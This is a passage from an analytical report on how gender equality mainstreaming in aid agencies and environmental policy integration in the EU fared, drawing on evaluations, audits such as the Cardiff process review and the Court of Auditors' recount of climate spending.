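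The first was that leaders did not keep supporting the policy. Their commitment was strong around the time of the Beijing conference but had faded by the end of the 1990s. Sixteen of the 26 evaluations blamed competing priorities. Norway's aid agency, for example, made women and gender equality a priority in 1997. By the mid-2000s, this priority had almost disappeared as the agency turned to corruption, HIV/AIDS, the environment and the Millennium Development Goals, a set of UN targets for reducing poverty. Agencies kept adding priorities without removing any. One evaluation summed up the common view among staff: "When you have 50 priorities, you have none."

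Few people's careers depended on the policy either. At UNICEF, the UN children's agency, evaluators interviewed 94 people who were not official gender contacts, and only two had gender equality among their main assignments. Staff at the World Food Programme used stock phrases from the gender policy throughout their performance reports, so it was impossible to tell what they had done. The World Bank designed an elaborate accountability system in 2001 but never put it into practice. The Bank's evaluators described much the same failures in 1995, 2005 and 2010.

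Twenty of the evaluations stressed the importance of incentives, and many evaluators recommended stronger ones as the solution. Risby and Todd agreed that the lack of incentives and accountability had limited results, but they warned that discussion of what incentive and accountability systems would achieve was "almost entirely hypothetical". No agency had a coherent system, so the evaluators' evidence that mainstreaming failed without strong incentives does not prove that stronger ones would make it succeed.

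The third conclusion was that agencies did not provide enough money or staff. In May 2009, the World Bank had 267 staff formally assigned to the environment and 16 to gender. A broader estimate that included part-time work put the gender figure at the equivalent of about 64 full-time posts. The European Commission cut its main fund for gender mainstreaming just as its programme of action was due to begin. Many agencies relied on "focal points", employees who were the contact for gender questions alongside their other duties. At the UN Development Programme, these were often the most junior people in the office and had no job description for the role.

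Agencies usually stopped using the procedures after a short burst of activity. In 22 of the 26 evaluations, agencies had not done enough gender analysis to influence their projects. Canada's agency required gender analysis for all its projects, but only about a tenth complied. Another 67 percent had some analysis that fell short of the agency's standard, and 23 percent had none. Dutch officials came to regard their screening test as "an administrative ritual". Evaluators could not find Norway's gender action plan in the archive.

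Monitoring was also poor. Norway's agency reviewed 63 of its evaluations and found that 38 did not mention gender. The lack of records made the other problems worse. Nobody could point to successes, so staff saw little reason to work on gender, which left even fewer successes to record. When agencies reported results, they tended to count the women who took part instead of asking whether relations between women and men had changed.

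The sixth conclusion concerned new forms of aid. In the 2000s, donors paid for fewer separate projects and put more money directly into governments' budgets or into reforms of a whole sector. Partner governments gained more control, and many gave gender a low priority. Of 307 World Bank loans for policy reform, 53 included at least one measure related to women or gender. Such measures made up less than 1 percent of all measures in these loans.

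The OECD's *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (2011), a shorter version of the review, concluded that no development organisation had yet made gender equality a full part of its culture. It also warned that when everyone is responsible for a goal, no one may take responsibility for it.

### How policy evaporates

The British aid department, DFID, is a good example of policy evaporation because evaluators could trace its commitment to gender equality from the central policy to the country offices. Risby and Todd describe the policy as well articulated, but the commitment had already weakened by the time staff wrote country and regional plans, which often paid little attention to gender. In the late 1990s, DFID mainstreamed gender training too, cutting back compulsory courses and trying to include the subject in others. Gender training effectively stopped, and nobody in the offices for Bosnia-Kosovo,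 India and Nigeria could remember receiving any.

Every DFID employee was in principle responsible for gender mainstreaming, but DFID held no one to account for it, and its evaluators concluded that "diffused responsibility all too easily equates to no responsibility". Evaluators called the gender manual that DFID published in 2002 excellent, but the staff they interviewed did not know it well. DFID also labelled its spending by relevance to gender equality. The labels mostly recorded what people intended when they designed a project, and more than 80 percent of the money that went into poorer countries' budgets had no gender label.

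Moderate losses can add up. If a commitment passes through five steps and each one keeps 70 percent of what reaches it, about 17 percent is left at the end. The 70 percent figure is invented for illustration and does not come from DFID or any other agency.

| Step | Share of the original commitment left |
|---|---|
| From policy to country plan | 70% |
| From country plan to project design | 49% |
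| From project design to budget | 34% |
| From budget to work on the ground | 24% |
| From work on the ground to monitoring and correction | 17% |

Every manager in this example could truthfully say that most of the commitment survived their step, yet only about 17 percent is left at the end. Fixing one step completely raises the total to only 24 percent. If each of the five steps kept 90 percent, 59 percent would survive. This may help explain why agencies gained so little from improving only their training or only their manuals.

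The calculation is much simpler than the way a real agency works. A determined project manager can restore something that the country plan left out, and poor monitoring can weaken the next policy as well as the current one. The calculation also supports a specialist body only if that body can act on its own, because most of the steps remain if it has to persuade the same departments to change their plans, budgets and projects.

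### Where mainstreaming worked

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from the Asian Development Bank, which attached gender action plans to individual loans after it adopted a new gender policy in 1998. The bank's *Gender Action Plans and Gender Equality Results* (2007) compares 12 loans in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Nepal and Pakistan. Three projects had carried out full plans, three had carried theirs out late or only in part, and four had no plan but included some provisions for women in their designs. The other two loans supported government reforms, and the bank released some of the money only after the government had made specified changes to its gender policies.

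The projects with full plans produced the widest range of benefits. More women joined community organisations, received training and used government services. Some earned more, and some gained more say in household decisions. Projects with partial plans achieved less. Those without plans brought some benefits but missed many opportunities. A livestock project in Nepal allowed a comparison over time because its managers introduced a plan after the project had started.

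The assessors also compared projects in the same country. In Pakistan and Bangladesh, custom limited women's movement and their part in public life. Rural projects with action plans found ways to work within these limits and gradually loosen them. Health and education projects there faced similar obstacles but did not carry out full plans or find comparable solutions.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of the plans. The bank's gender division published it, and the bank's gender specialists helped make the assessments. It covered only 12 loans, all still in progress, and managers who carry out a full plan may be better at running projects anyway. Later evaluations were more cautious. Risby and Todd report that the bank still struggled to carry its plans over from project design to supervision, and often did not make clear who was accountable for them.

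Even so, the successful projects suggest some conditions under which mainstreaming works. Their plans set targets and tasks for each part of the project, and managers revised the plans when work began. The project teams included gender specialists, and the government bodies running the projects supported the plans. The reform loans added a financial incentive, since a government that did not act would not receive all the money. Aid agencies' own staff rarely faced a comparable incentive.

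Australia's aid agency came closest to the accountability that evaluators had recommended. It made gender equality a guiding principle of its whole aid programme and gave senior and middle managers direct responsibility for results. From 2008 it required monitoring and annual reviews of the gender plans in its programmes, and it increased its gender specialists from one to six, including one at director level. Risby and Todd found no other donor that reported this combination. The agency acknowledged, however, that in the short term it would still mostly measure its own work rather than changes in equality.

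Across all the agencies, results were concentrated in health and education, partly because they were easier to count there, for example by recording how many girls attended school. The more important reason is that gender equality fitted these departments' existing missions. An education official who gets more girls into school also raises enrolment. In Kenya, trainers told Swedish evaluators that gender training had been a "real eye-opener" for some district engineers, all of them men. But the trainers thought it unrealistic to expect the engineers to champion gender equality, because their superiors would judge them by the quality of their roads.

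Agencies found it much easier to pursue gender equality where it supported their main task than where it competed for time and money, as we would expect from dilution. One option Risby and Todd proposed was for agencies to build on health and education first, then add related fields such as small loans and labour policy, rather than trying to change everything at once.

### The record since 2011

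Later evaluations describe agencies that pay more attention to gender but often measure that attention instead of the results. The African Development Bank's *Evaluation Synthesis of Gender Mainstreaming at the AfDB* (2020) examined the bank itself, which the 2011 review had left out, so the two can't be read as a before-and-after comparison. By 2018, seven of the bank's eight new country strategies took account of gender, though a strategy needed only one gender-related output or outcome to qualify. The bank had also begun to give projects a gender marker, a rating of how far their design addresses equality. It marked 59 percent of the projects it approved in 2018, against a target of 90 percent by 2020.

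The bank repeated an old mistake with its focal points. It appointed 85 in 2015 and had 105 by 2016, but by 2019 nobody had documented any results from them. Full-time specialists in the regional offices did better. They brought expertise closer to the projects, and the people who worked with them were mostly positive about them, although there were too few specialists and some knew little about particular sectors.

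A planned dam project in Morocco shows the value of this expertise. The bank had made sure that the consultants' instructions for assessing the project's social effects covered gender. That met the requirement on paper, but the consultants had no relevant expertise and mostly interviewed heads of households. As a result, 93 percent of the people they spoke to in the community that would have to move were men.

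The World Bank Group's recent experience partly tests the accountability that the 2011 review had called hypothetical. In 2017, the World Bank introduced a gender tag for projects that identified a gap between men and women, included action to close it and had a way to measure progress. It aimed for at least 55 percent of the projects supported by its fund for the poorest countries to meet these criteria. The Center for Global Development's *Gender and Development* (2025) collects written answers from evaluators at four development banks. The World Bank Group's evaluators say that the criteria became less strict over time, until nearly all projects had the tag in 2024. Ambitious projects received the same tag as those that met only minimum standards. Senior managers had pushed for more tagging without providing resources to match.

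The Asian Development Bank had a similar problem. In a staff survey, 67 percent of respondents said complying with internal guidelines strongly motivated them to include gender in their work. The bank's target was easier to meet on paper than in a project, and some staff described adding superficial indicators to get a project into a higher category. Only 12 percent had received training in how to change the underlying causes of inequality, which by then was the bank's more ambitious aim. Most staff also said they personally valued gender equality, so indifference does not explain the superficial indicators.

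The banks mostly held people to account for labels, so these cases do not prove that accountability fails. The European Investment Bank's evaluators found that gender still rarely featured in employees' performance objectives. But the cases suggest that stronger incentives can produce better paperwork if the agency cannot measure, or does not check, what happens afterwards. The World Bank has since revised its tag to separate the most ambitious projects from the rest, but it is too early to know whether this will work.

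*Evaluation insights on International Financial Institutions' support to gender mainstreaming* (2025), a review by the evaluation department of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, combines findings from several of these institutions. It includes one of the few figures on completed work. Of 72 Asian Development Bank projects approved between 2005 and 2015, 47 (65 percent) delivered the gender results they had promised. Projects that succeeded on gender also tended to succeed overall. Good gender planning may have helped, but well-run projects would probably do better on both measures anyway.

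The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, found similar weaknesses at the European Commission. The EU's treaties require it to promote equality between women and men in all its activities, which gave the goal a stronger legal basis than most aid agencies' policies did. Yet *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021) concluded that the Commission had not lived up to its commitment. The Commission had rarely analysed how spending programmes would affect women and men, had few suitable targets and indicators, and published little about the results. It had strengthened its arrangements for promoting mainstreaming, but the auditors thought these were not yet enough.

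Performance has improved in some respects. Awareness of gender equality has grown considerably at the World Bank Group, and more of its work now addresses violence against women. The Asian Development Bank includes gender measures in more of its loans for policy reform, where the World Bank had done little on gender before 2010. Agencies also make better use of specialists in some places. The European Investment Bank's evaluators found more meaningful results where specialists joined projects early and worked on them directly than where staff relied on tags and checklists.

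But evaluators still find some of the weaknesses their predecessors described in the 1990s. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, 96 percent of the operational staff who answered a survey said they were motivated to work on gender equality. Meanwhile, the agency had cut the time and money for designing projects and added requirements on gender, young people, the environment and nutrition. Its evaluators found that information about gender was "diluted" among the other requirements.

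### What happened to the specialists

Many aid agencies reduced their specialist staff while telling everyone else to take on gender equality work. Risby and Todd list eight agencies that had closed gender departments, cut or failed to replace specialists, or relied on a few junior or part-time staff, according to evaluations from the previous decade. The World Food Programme had started with unusually committed leaders, then disbanded its gender unit. The OECD version of the review adds that agencies short of money often cut gender expertise before other areas of work.

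Agencies that kept their specialists did not always listen to them. Risby and Todd found that setting up gender units or hiring more specialists had not produced effective leadership, because the specialists had no power over their agencies' operations. USAID's women's office had the same problem in the 1970s. Under both the weak specialist units and the weak mainstreaming policies, the people responsible for the goal could not make anyone else act on it.

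The UN tried to give its gender equality specialists more influence in 2010, when the General Assembly merged four small bodies to create UN Women. The new agency's head holds the rank of Under-Secretary-General, one of the most senior in the UN. UN Women runs its own programmes, supports governments and coordinates the rest of the UN's work on gender equality. Other UN agencies kept their own duties under mainstreaming. UN Women's founders hoped for about $500 million a year, but it raised less than half of that in 2011.

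UN Women cannot order another agency to change a programme, but it helps run a system, adopted in 2012, under which UN bodies rate themselves against common standards on matters such as leadership, staff and spending. The share of ratings that met or exceeded the standards roughly doubled in the first five years. This suggests progress, and the system has lasted longer than many earlier action plans. However, because the bodies rate themselves and the standards mostly cover internal procedures, the figures have some of the same limits as the World Bank's tags.

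National governments have specialist bodies too, which political scientists call "women's policy agencies". The term covers any state body whose official task is to advance women's rights or status, from a small advisory office to a full ministry. In *The Politics of State Feminism* (2010), Dorothy McBride and Amy Mazur studied 130 policy debates in 13 Western democracies, on subjects such as abortion, job training and political representation. They looked at whether each agency had supported the women's movement's aims and whether the movement had got what it wanted. Some agencies were valuable allies, but others were merely symbolic, and movements sometimes succeeded without an agency's help.

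Laurel Weldon's *Protest, Policy, and the Problem of Violence Against Women* (2002) compared 36 democracies and found that governments did more about violence against women where a strong, independent women's movement existed alongside an effective gender equality agency, meaning one with its own resources and the authority to coordinate policy across departments. The comparison doesn't prove that these conditions caused governments to do more, since governments that already cared about the subject may have been more willing to create strong agencies. But it fits the evidence from aid agencies that a specialist body needs powers, and it suggests that organised outside pressure can help such a body use them.

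Many women's ministries lack such powers. The Asian Development Bank's evaluators, in the Center for Global Development answers, report that several were short of money and staff and too weak to drive reform across government. In Fiji, the Ministry of Economy led, with the bank's support, a reform to take gender into account in the national budget. It already worked with other ministries on their spending, which gave it influence that a women's ministry would have struggled to match. The International Fund for Agricultural Development's evaluators found cases in Cambodia and Ethiopia where working with gender staff inside the agriculture ministry reportedly produced better results than working with the women's ministry.

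### Does the record condemn mainstreaming?

Supporters of mainstreaming can reply that most agencies never tried it as its designers intended. The Economic and Social Council said in 1997 that mainstreaming should not replace gender units and would need adequate money and staff. UN guidance described a strong central unit with a network of specialists across the organisation. An agency that made everyone responsible and then dismissed its specialists had adopted only the cheaper part of this plan. Results were better at the Asian Development Bank and the European Investment Bank, where specialists worked directly on projects, which supports this reply.

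The reply is less convincing as a defence of mainstreaming in practice. Once gender equality is officially everyone's job, a manager who needs to save money can more easily argue that dedicated posts are unnecessary. DFID, for instance, added gender to the duties of its social development advisers, who were more concerned with poverty, instead of building up a group of gender specialists. Risby and Todd do not show that mainstreaming caused the cuts, which they attribute mainly to leaders' loss of interest. But a policy that depends on specialists needs a way to protect them when that interest fades, and few agencies had one.

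Keeping the specialists can create a different problem. Sweden's aid agency had focal points who knew a great deal about gender, but their embassy colleagues treated the subject as the focal points' job. The Asian Development Bank recently moved its gender experts into a single division, which should make their work easier to coordinate. The EBRD review reports that the move could also weaken the experts' links with the departments that run projects and leave the bank too dependent on a small team.

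## What happened when environmental protection was written into other policies?

The European Union has had a legal duty to build environmental protection into its other policies since 1987. Farm, transport, energy and finance ministers have all worked on plans to do this, but most of the plans added little to what ministers were already doing. The European Commission has counted more than €200 billion of the EU budget as climate spending, though auditors later concluded that about a third of that should not have counted. Integration had more effect where someone outside the department could withhold money or enforce a numerical limit.

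### The treaty duty

The ministries that build motorways, pay farm subsidies and set fishing quotas make many of the decisions that damage the environment. An environment ministry can regulate some of the damage afterwards. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, a UN body led by Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, concluded that governments should make economic and sectoral agencies "directly responsible and fully accountable" for the ecological effects of their own policies and budgets (Persson 2004, *Environmental Policy Integration*).

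The EU had been moving in this direction since the 1970s, according to *Environmental policy integration in the EU* (2012), a history by the Institute for European Environmental Policy. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, made integration a legal principle. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 applied it to "other Community policies", which left room to argue that some policies were exempt. In 1997 the Amsterdam Treaty extended the duty to all Community policies and activities. The duty is now in Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

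The duty is broad but hard to enforce. A failure to integrate might breach the treaty, but Fergusson, Coffey and colleagues (2001), in *The Effectiveness of EU Council Integration Strategies and Options for Carrying Forward*, thought a breach would be difficult to prove. The treaty does not specify how much weight a farm minister must give to a polluted river, so a minister who considered the river and did nothing could plausibly claim to have complied.

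The Commission first tried to apply the principle to its own work. In 1993 it set up an integration unit in its environment department, chose an integration "correspondent" in each of the other departments, and planned to mark proposals with a green star if they needed an environmental appraisal. Two years later it admitted that these measures had had limited impact. IEEP reports that the other departments never supported the measures as the environment department had hoped, and made little use of the green stars. Much like the gender focal points in aid agencies, the correspondents were responsible for a goal that their colleagues could ignore.

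### Weighing the environment or giving it priority

Researchers disagree about what integration requires when an environmental goal conflicts with a department's own. On the weaker interpretation, the department considers the environment along with its other concerns, removes contradictions between policies and looks for measures that help both goals. The political scientists William Lafferty and Eivind Hovden regard this as little more than good policymaking. In a 2003 article, they argued that environmental objectives should have "principled priority" over departments' own objectives.

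Their main reason is that some damage is irreversible. If a policy threatens natural systems that life depends on, they do not think a government can simply weigh the loss against faster journeys or cheaper food. But the environment's priority is not absolute, because elected politicians in a democracy can still decide against it, though they should do so openly.

Suppose a transport ministry can save €50 million by routing a motorway through a wetland instead of around it, and economists value the wetland at €40 million. A ministry that weighs the saving against the wetland's value will build through it. Under principled priority, the ministry would build around the wetland unless politicians expressly decided otherwise.

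Now suppose the wetland is worth €80 million. Weighing should protect it. But a ministry that cares mainly about roads may give environmental losses only half their proper weight, without recording that it has done so. It then counts the wetland as €40 million and builds the motorway anyway. The political scientist Angela Liberatore warned of this in 1997 and called it dilution. She wrote that integration "assumes a form of reciprocity", and argued that if environmental and sectoral goals do not have similar weight, the environmental goal is diluted instead of integrated. Persson notes that similar weight is difficult to measure, and that people may find it too strict a test or not strict enough.

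Ministries also have to decide who makes the trade-off. Persson found that the Swedish government had set no overall order of priority between environmental and other goals, so officials, sometimes a single civil servant, had to resolve the conflicts. In 2023 the British government considered a duty of the weaker kind, which would have required regulators to have regard to its AI principles. A regulator could have regard to safety and still decide that something else mattered more.

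### The Cardiff process, step by step

The EU's most ambitious attempt to write environmental protection into its other policies began in December 1997, when the heads of government, on Sweden's initiative, asked the Commission for a strategy. The Commission delivered it in June 1998, in time for a summit in Cardiff, and the effort became known as the Cardiff process.

It was directed at the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states agree laws and policies. The Council meets in different "formations" depending on the subject, such as the Agriculture Council for farm ministers and Ecofin for finance ministers. The heads of government asked the relevant formations to write their own strategies for integrating the environment into their work, choose indicators and monitor progress. Agriculture, energy and transport ministers went first. Three more formations joined in December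 1998 and another three in June 1999.

In December 1999 the first three formations submitted strategies to a summit in Helsinki. The heads of government then asked all nine to produce comprehensive strategies, which could include timetables and indicators, by June 2001. These were supposed to be implemented immediately and evaluated regularly.

The people who wrote each strategy were therefore also its main subjects. The country holding the Council's presidency, which changes every six months, usually supplied a draft, and national officials negotiated the text in working groups. Sometimes the Commission did much of the drafting. Fergusson and colleagues found no evidence that the Council had formally consulted industry or environmental groups. No Council formation asked the European Environment Agency, the EU's environmental data body, for new work, and they made very little use of its existing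 reports.

The heads of government were supposed to check the results at their summits. Interviewees said the leaders did not discuss the subject, although their involvement gave it status and deadlines. The Council's secretariat had neither the remit nor the capacity to coordinate the strategies, and no group of ministers within the Council had the job of reviewing the others' work. The European Parliament, whose committees were also divided by sector, hardly took part.

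### What the nine strategies contained

Fergusson and colleagues assessed the strategies in a report for the British environment ministry in early 2001. Most of them worked at the same institute that produced the later history. They rated each strategy on 15 criteria, such as its scientific basis, targets, timetable and arrangements for monitoring. They also conducted interviews with participants and stakeholders, more than 50 according to their summary but about 40 according to their introduction. The table adds up their ratings for each formation.

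| Council formation | Joined | Relatively full treatment | Some effort | Little attention | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | June 1998 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Energy | June 1998 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Transport | June 1998 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Development | December 1998 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Industry | December 1998 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Internal Market | December 1998 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
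| Ecofin | June 1999 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| General Affairs | June 1999 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Fisheries | June 1999 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Only eight of the 135 ratings were for relatively full treatment. The General Affairs Council, which dealt with trade and foreign policy, had not yet agreed a text, so its ratings reflect delay more than poor content. But all nine formations scored nothing for scientific basis or targets. The Finnish presidency had suggested targets, and the ministers even left out some they had already accepted elsewhere.

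Transport ministers did best, with a joint group of transport and environment experts from national governments and a set of indicators far more advanced than anything in the other sectors. Agriculture ministers relied heavily on a reform package already under way, while industry ministers promised a full strategy by 2004. Finance ministers partly reversed the task by stressing the need to put economic and social considerations into environmental policy, so Liberatore's reciprocity could evidently work in the wrong direction.

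It was hard to find a single new measure in the strategies that came specifically from the Cardiff process. Many ministers were also reluctant to be too explicit about their sectors' environmental problems. This weakness is predictable when a department assesses itself, because a frank account gives its critics material.

Nearly everyone interviewed nevertheless thought the process was useful. It had involved new people, raised awareness of the treaty duty and led to some new integration units and committees. Sectoral officials were more positive than environment ministries and campaign groups. The interviewees could all name good examples of integration, but very few had come from the Cardiff process. Where a sector had made progress, it was more likely due to other pressures, such as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

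In February 2024, the British government similarly asked existing regulators to publish plans for AI, leaving them to describe their own risks and propose their own work. The regulators at least had enforcement powers in their fields, whereas ministers did not need such powers to write a strategy.

### Why the process faded

Fergusson and colleagues recommended continuing the process with clearer guidelines, a review committee and a new timetable. A few of the missing strategies appeared over the next year. In October 2002, environment ministers asked to extend the process to seven more fields, including health, education and research, even though the existing strategies had produced few results.

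The European Commission's *Integrating environmental considerations into other policy areas* (2004) was meant to be the first annual check on delivery. The Commission judged the results "mixed". It said the process had helped bring about action on renewable energy and energy efficiency, and that recent farm reforms had contributed to its aims. But it found that the commitments had largely yet to produce environmental results. Several Council formations had treated the process as a formality imposed by the heads of government, and many considered their work finished once they had written a strategy. Only a few had planned regular reviews.

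The most telling finding was that many of the biggest steps forward had followed crises, including food scares, collapsing fish stocks and disasters at sea, and had not come from the strategies. The institution that reached this unflattering conclusion had helped design the process, which makes the conclusion more credible than the praise.

The figures for individual sectors are also weak evidence of Cardiff's effect. Carbon dioxide emissions from EU manufacturing fell by more than 11 percent between 1985 and 2000 while production rose by 31 percent, but most of that period was before the Cardiff process began. Greenhouse gas emissions from transport, the sector with the best strategy, rose by 20 percent between 1990 and 2000, but most of that increase also came before the process began, so it doesn't show that the strategy failed.

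The stocktaking came out in June 2004, too late for the spring summit it was supposed to inform. By then the heads of government were concentrating on growth and jobs. The environment took up four of the 80 paragraphs in that summit's conclusions, which did not mention Cardiff. The next year's conclusions did not refer to the future of the Cardiff process either. A British plan to revive the process later in 2005 had little substance, and in 2012 IEEP described the process as "in limbo". The treaty duty was still in force, but the governments that had pushed the work forward when they held the presidency, mainly northern ones, had lost interest.

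The aim had also changed. From 2001, EU leaders increasingly spoke of sustainable development, with economic, social and environmental "pillars". Officials could now balance the environment against the other two and describe the result as integration. The Commission replaced its green stars with impact assessments covering all three pillars. It chose 43 proposals for detailed assessment in 2003, but by early 2004 it had finished assessing only 16 of them, plus five others, in a programme of 580 proposals. An early IEEP evaluation found that these assessments gave more attention to economic effects.

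Later assessments were checked more strictly. In 2006 the Commission created a board that could send a poor assessment back for revision and whose opinions were made public. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2010 that impact assessments had been effective in supporting decisions. That finding is better than the Cardiff record, but it concerns the quality of decision-making across all three pillars (economic, social and environmental) and does not show that the environment was given more weight.

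### What the wider research found

Governments outside the EU institutions have tried many other methods. Mullally and Dunphy (2015), in *State of Play Review of Environmental Policy Integration Literature*, describe three groups of instruments that appear throughout the research:

- Communicative instruments state a goal or a plan. They include constitutional provisions and national sustainability strategies.
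- Organisational instruments change who works on the problem, for example by putting environmental units in other ministries or setting up a "green cabinet" of ministers.
- Procedural instruments change how officials reach decisions, through environmental assessments or budget rules.

The Cardiff strategies were mostly communicative instruments. Governments can produce such documents quickly because they do not have to move staff or give anyone a veto, but a later government can forget them just as quickly. Organisational and procedural instruments are harder to ignore, but departments still ignored the Commission's correspondents and green stars.

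Jordan and Lenschow (2010), in *Policy paper environmental policy integration*, reviewed research on the concept of integrating environmental protection into other policies, its implementation and its effects. They found widespread political commitment to the idea, especially in industrialised countries, but deep disagreement about how to apply it. Practice appeared to lag well behind commitment, although they warned that the evidence for even this common view was fragmented. They also found few best practices that countries could easily copy from one another.

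Knowledge of outcomes was "very sparse indeed", and governments seemed badly prepared to improve it. A later book chapter, *Policy integration*, quotes the remark that many environmentalists would say "principles are only principles and process is only process". For them, the real test is the state of the environment. Researchers seldom apply that test because so many other things affect the result. If a river becomes cleaner after a farm reform, the cause may be the reform, expensive fertiliser, a wet year or a separate law on nitrates.

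A government that chooses integration cannot point to a well-measured record of success, though the lack of evidence on outcomes does not show that integration had no effect. Five years later, Mullally and Dunphy still found the environmental effects very difficult to determine, and most of the analysis they reviewed covered only what governments had produced on paper. They also reported that the links between a strategy's objectives and the indicators for monitoring it were usually weak.

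More recent reviews of related policies describe the same gap. *Mainstreaming climate adaptation* (Runhaar and colleagues, 2018) found that governments had often included adaptation in their plans without taking much concrete action afterwards. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 3,000 studies. The UN adopted these goals in 2015, and they cover poverty and health as well as the environment. The review found that the goals had changed how governments talked about sustainable development but had rarely changed laws or budgets.

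### How the EU overstated its climate spending

The EU set a target of spending at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. In 2021 the Commission reported that it had met the target by spending €216 billion, or 20.1 percent. The European Court of Auditors recalculated climate spending in the main programmes in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) and arrived at about €144 billion, or 13 percent. The Commission had overstated the total by at least €72 billion.

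The difference came mainly from how the Commission tagged its spending. Officials gave each project, measure or policy area one of three coefficients. They counted 100 percent of the money if they expected a significant contribution to climate goals, 40 percent if they expected a moderate one, and nothing if they expected little or none. So €10 million for a programme expected to make a moderate contribution counted as €4 million of climate spending. The system was cheap and easy to use, but the Commission had adapted it from labels for development aid, which the OECD had designed to give a rough indication, not exact sums.

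The three coefficients are far apart, so a generous choice can add billions. The auditors kept the Commission's scale and changed the coefficients they thought the evidence did not support.

| Spending | Commission's count | Auditors' count | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm payments outside the "greening" scheme | €17.5 billion | 0 | Weak rules and low penalties |
| Farming in areas with natural constraints | €16.1 billion | 0 | No direct climate aim |
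| Agri-environment-climate measures | €15.7 billion | €6.3 billion | Some schemes had little effect on climate |
| Rural services and local development | €11.6 billion | 0 | Few projects had a link to climate |
| Organic farming | €7.5 billion | €3.0 billion | Lower yields can move emissions elsewhere |
| Rail, under the EU's main infrastructure fund | €15.3 billion | €6.1 billion | Similar projects counted at 40 percent in other funds |
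| Electricity, under the same fund | €2.8 billion | €1.1 billion | Much of the electricity was not renewable |

The largest farm item rested on an assumption about penalties. EU farmers receive direct payments, partly on condition that they follow rules on matters such as soil erosion and animal welfare. The Commission took 20 percent of the payments outside the greening scheme, which it said reflected the penalty for breaking the rules, and applied the 40 percent coefficient to that share. It therefore counted 8 percent of a very large sum. In practice, penalties were well below 20 percent and farmers often got only a warning. The auditors also thought that a contribution of 8 percent was insignificant, so the coefficient should have been zero.

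Agriculture accounted for more than 80 percent of the overstatement. It made up half of the climate spending the Commission had reported, yet EU farm emissions had not fallen since 2010. For rural services, the auditors used a sample of 17 projects from their earlier work. Ten were local roads, and two were linked to climate action.

The method counted only expected benefits and did not subtract money for projects that might raise emissions. The Commission had no system for monitoring the climate results. Most of the figures covered planned or committed money, some of which might never be spent. The Commission also revised its coefficients for the infrastructure fund retroactively, which raised the fund's reported contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. When auditors earlier asked it to correct its coefficients for rural spending, it replied that the method needed to stay stable.

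The auditors call their figures indicative, and some of their judgments are open to dispute. A sample of 17 projects is weak evidence for removing billions of euros. But they left in €28 billion for greening, a scheme to reward climate-friendly farming, because it formally complied with the method. An evaluation for the Commission had found greening's effect on emissions "highly uncertain, but probably low", and other studies found changes in farming practice on only 2 to 5 percent of farmland, so the auditors' figure of 13 percent may still be too high.

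The World Bank's gender tags had a similar weakness, but independent auditors recalculated the EU's whole total, and without them the official record would show a complete success. The spending target had given officials a reason to find money that could count towards it.

### Where integration had more force

Sweden seems a likely place to find a stronger result, since it had championed environmental policy integration in Europe. In 1998 its government made 24 central agencies responsible for the environmental effects of their sectors. Each agency had to identify those effects, prepare possible objectives and strategies, make sure that action followed, monitor progress and work with others in the sector. The next year parliament adopted fifteen national environmental objectives, which were later given interim targets and a full evaluation every four years.

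Sweden's approach was far more specific than Cardiff, but its results were still limited. A 2004 evaluation by the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency found that the agencies considered their mandate unclear and had trouble combining it with other environmental duties, as Persson reports. Agencies with clear environmental effects lacked money, had conflicting goals or did not have the authority to act. Those with indirect effects often lacked the knowledge to work out what the duty meant for them. The sector objectives that were supposed to follow from the national ones had not materialised.

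The European Parliament got further by threatening to withhold money. More than a third of the EU's 1996 budget was for the Structural and Cohesion Funds, which pay for development in poorer regions. When Parliament was considering that budget in 1995, members proposed to freeze half of these funds unless the Commission published a code of conduct by 15 November. The code had to require environmental appraisals of everything the funds paid for, along with continuous monitoring and regular reports.

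The Commission responded with a ten-point plan. Two commissioners also promised in writing that every project above 50 million ecus, the euro's predecessor, would undergo an environmental appraisal. The Parliament withdrew its threat, and the final budget required spending from the funds to comply with EU environmental law.

In 2000 the Commission also threatened to withdraw regional funding from countries that ignored important parts of the Habitats Directive, a law protecting wildlife sites. It did so partly in response to a resolution from the Parliament. IEEP credits the coordination between Commission departments with more concerted efforts to carry out environmental law, particularly this directive.

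The Parliament's 1995 threat produced promises and procedures, but IEEP does not measure how many harmful projects it prevented. More than a decade later, campaigners were still criticising the funds for supporting high-carbon projects. Even so, the threat led to a specific commitment within months, and the Cardiff process mostly failed to produce such commitments in six years. The Parliament had a lawful power over something the regional policy department needed, and it set a deadline and a test that outsiders could check.

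In 2004 the European Commission expected the EU to miss its non-binding goal of 12 percent renewable energy by 2010 without further measures. A 2009 law then gave each country a binding target for 2020, adding up to 20 percent for the EU as a whole. The share reached 19.7 percent in 2019 and an estimated 21.3 percent in 2020, according to figures the European Court of Auditors cites. The two targets used different measures of energy consumption, wind and solar power had become much cheaper, and the pandemic affected energy use in 2020. The binding targets therefore cannot explain all of the improvement, but energy ministries could not quietly drop them from their strategies.

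The EU also met its target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020. It had already cut them by 24 percent in 2019. Part of its climate policy limited emissions directly. Power stations and factories had to surrender an allowance for every tonne they emitted, and the total number of allowances fell each year. The Commission attributes most national energy savings to legal obligations or taxes, and less to public investment. Emissions could fall even though the climate budget was overstated, because much of the work of cutting them did not depend on departments tagging their spending correctly.

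### Integration came on top of environment ministries

The Brundtland commission wrote that existing environmental policies and agencies "must be maintained and even strengthened" while other departments took on new duties. Governments largely followed this advice. When the Cardiff process began, the EU already had an environment department in the Commission, a separate data agency and a large body of environmental law. Member states had their own environment ministries and inspectors.

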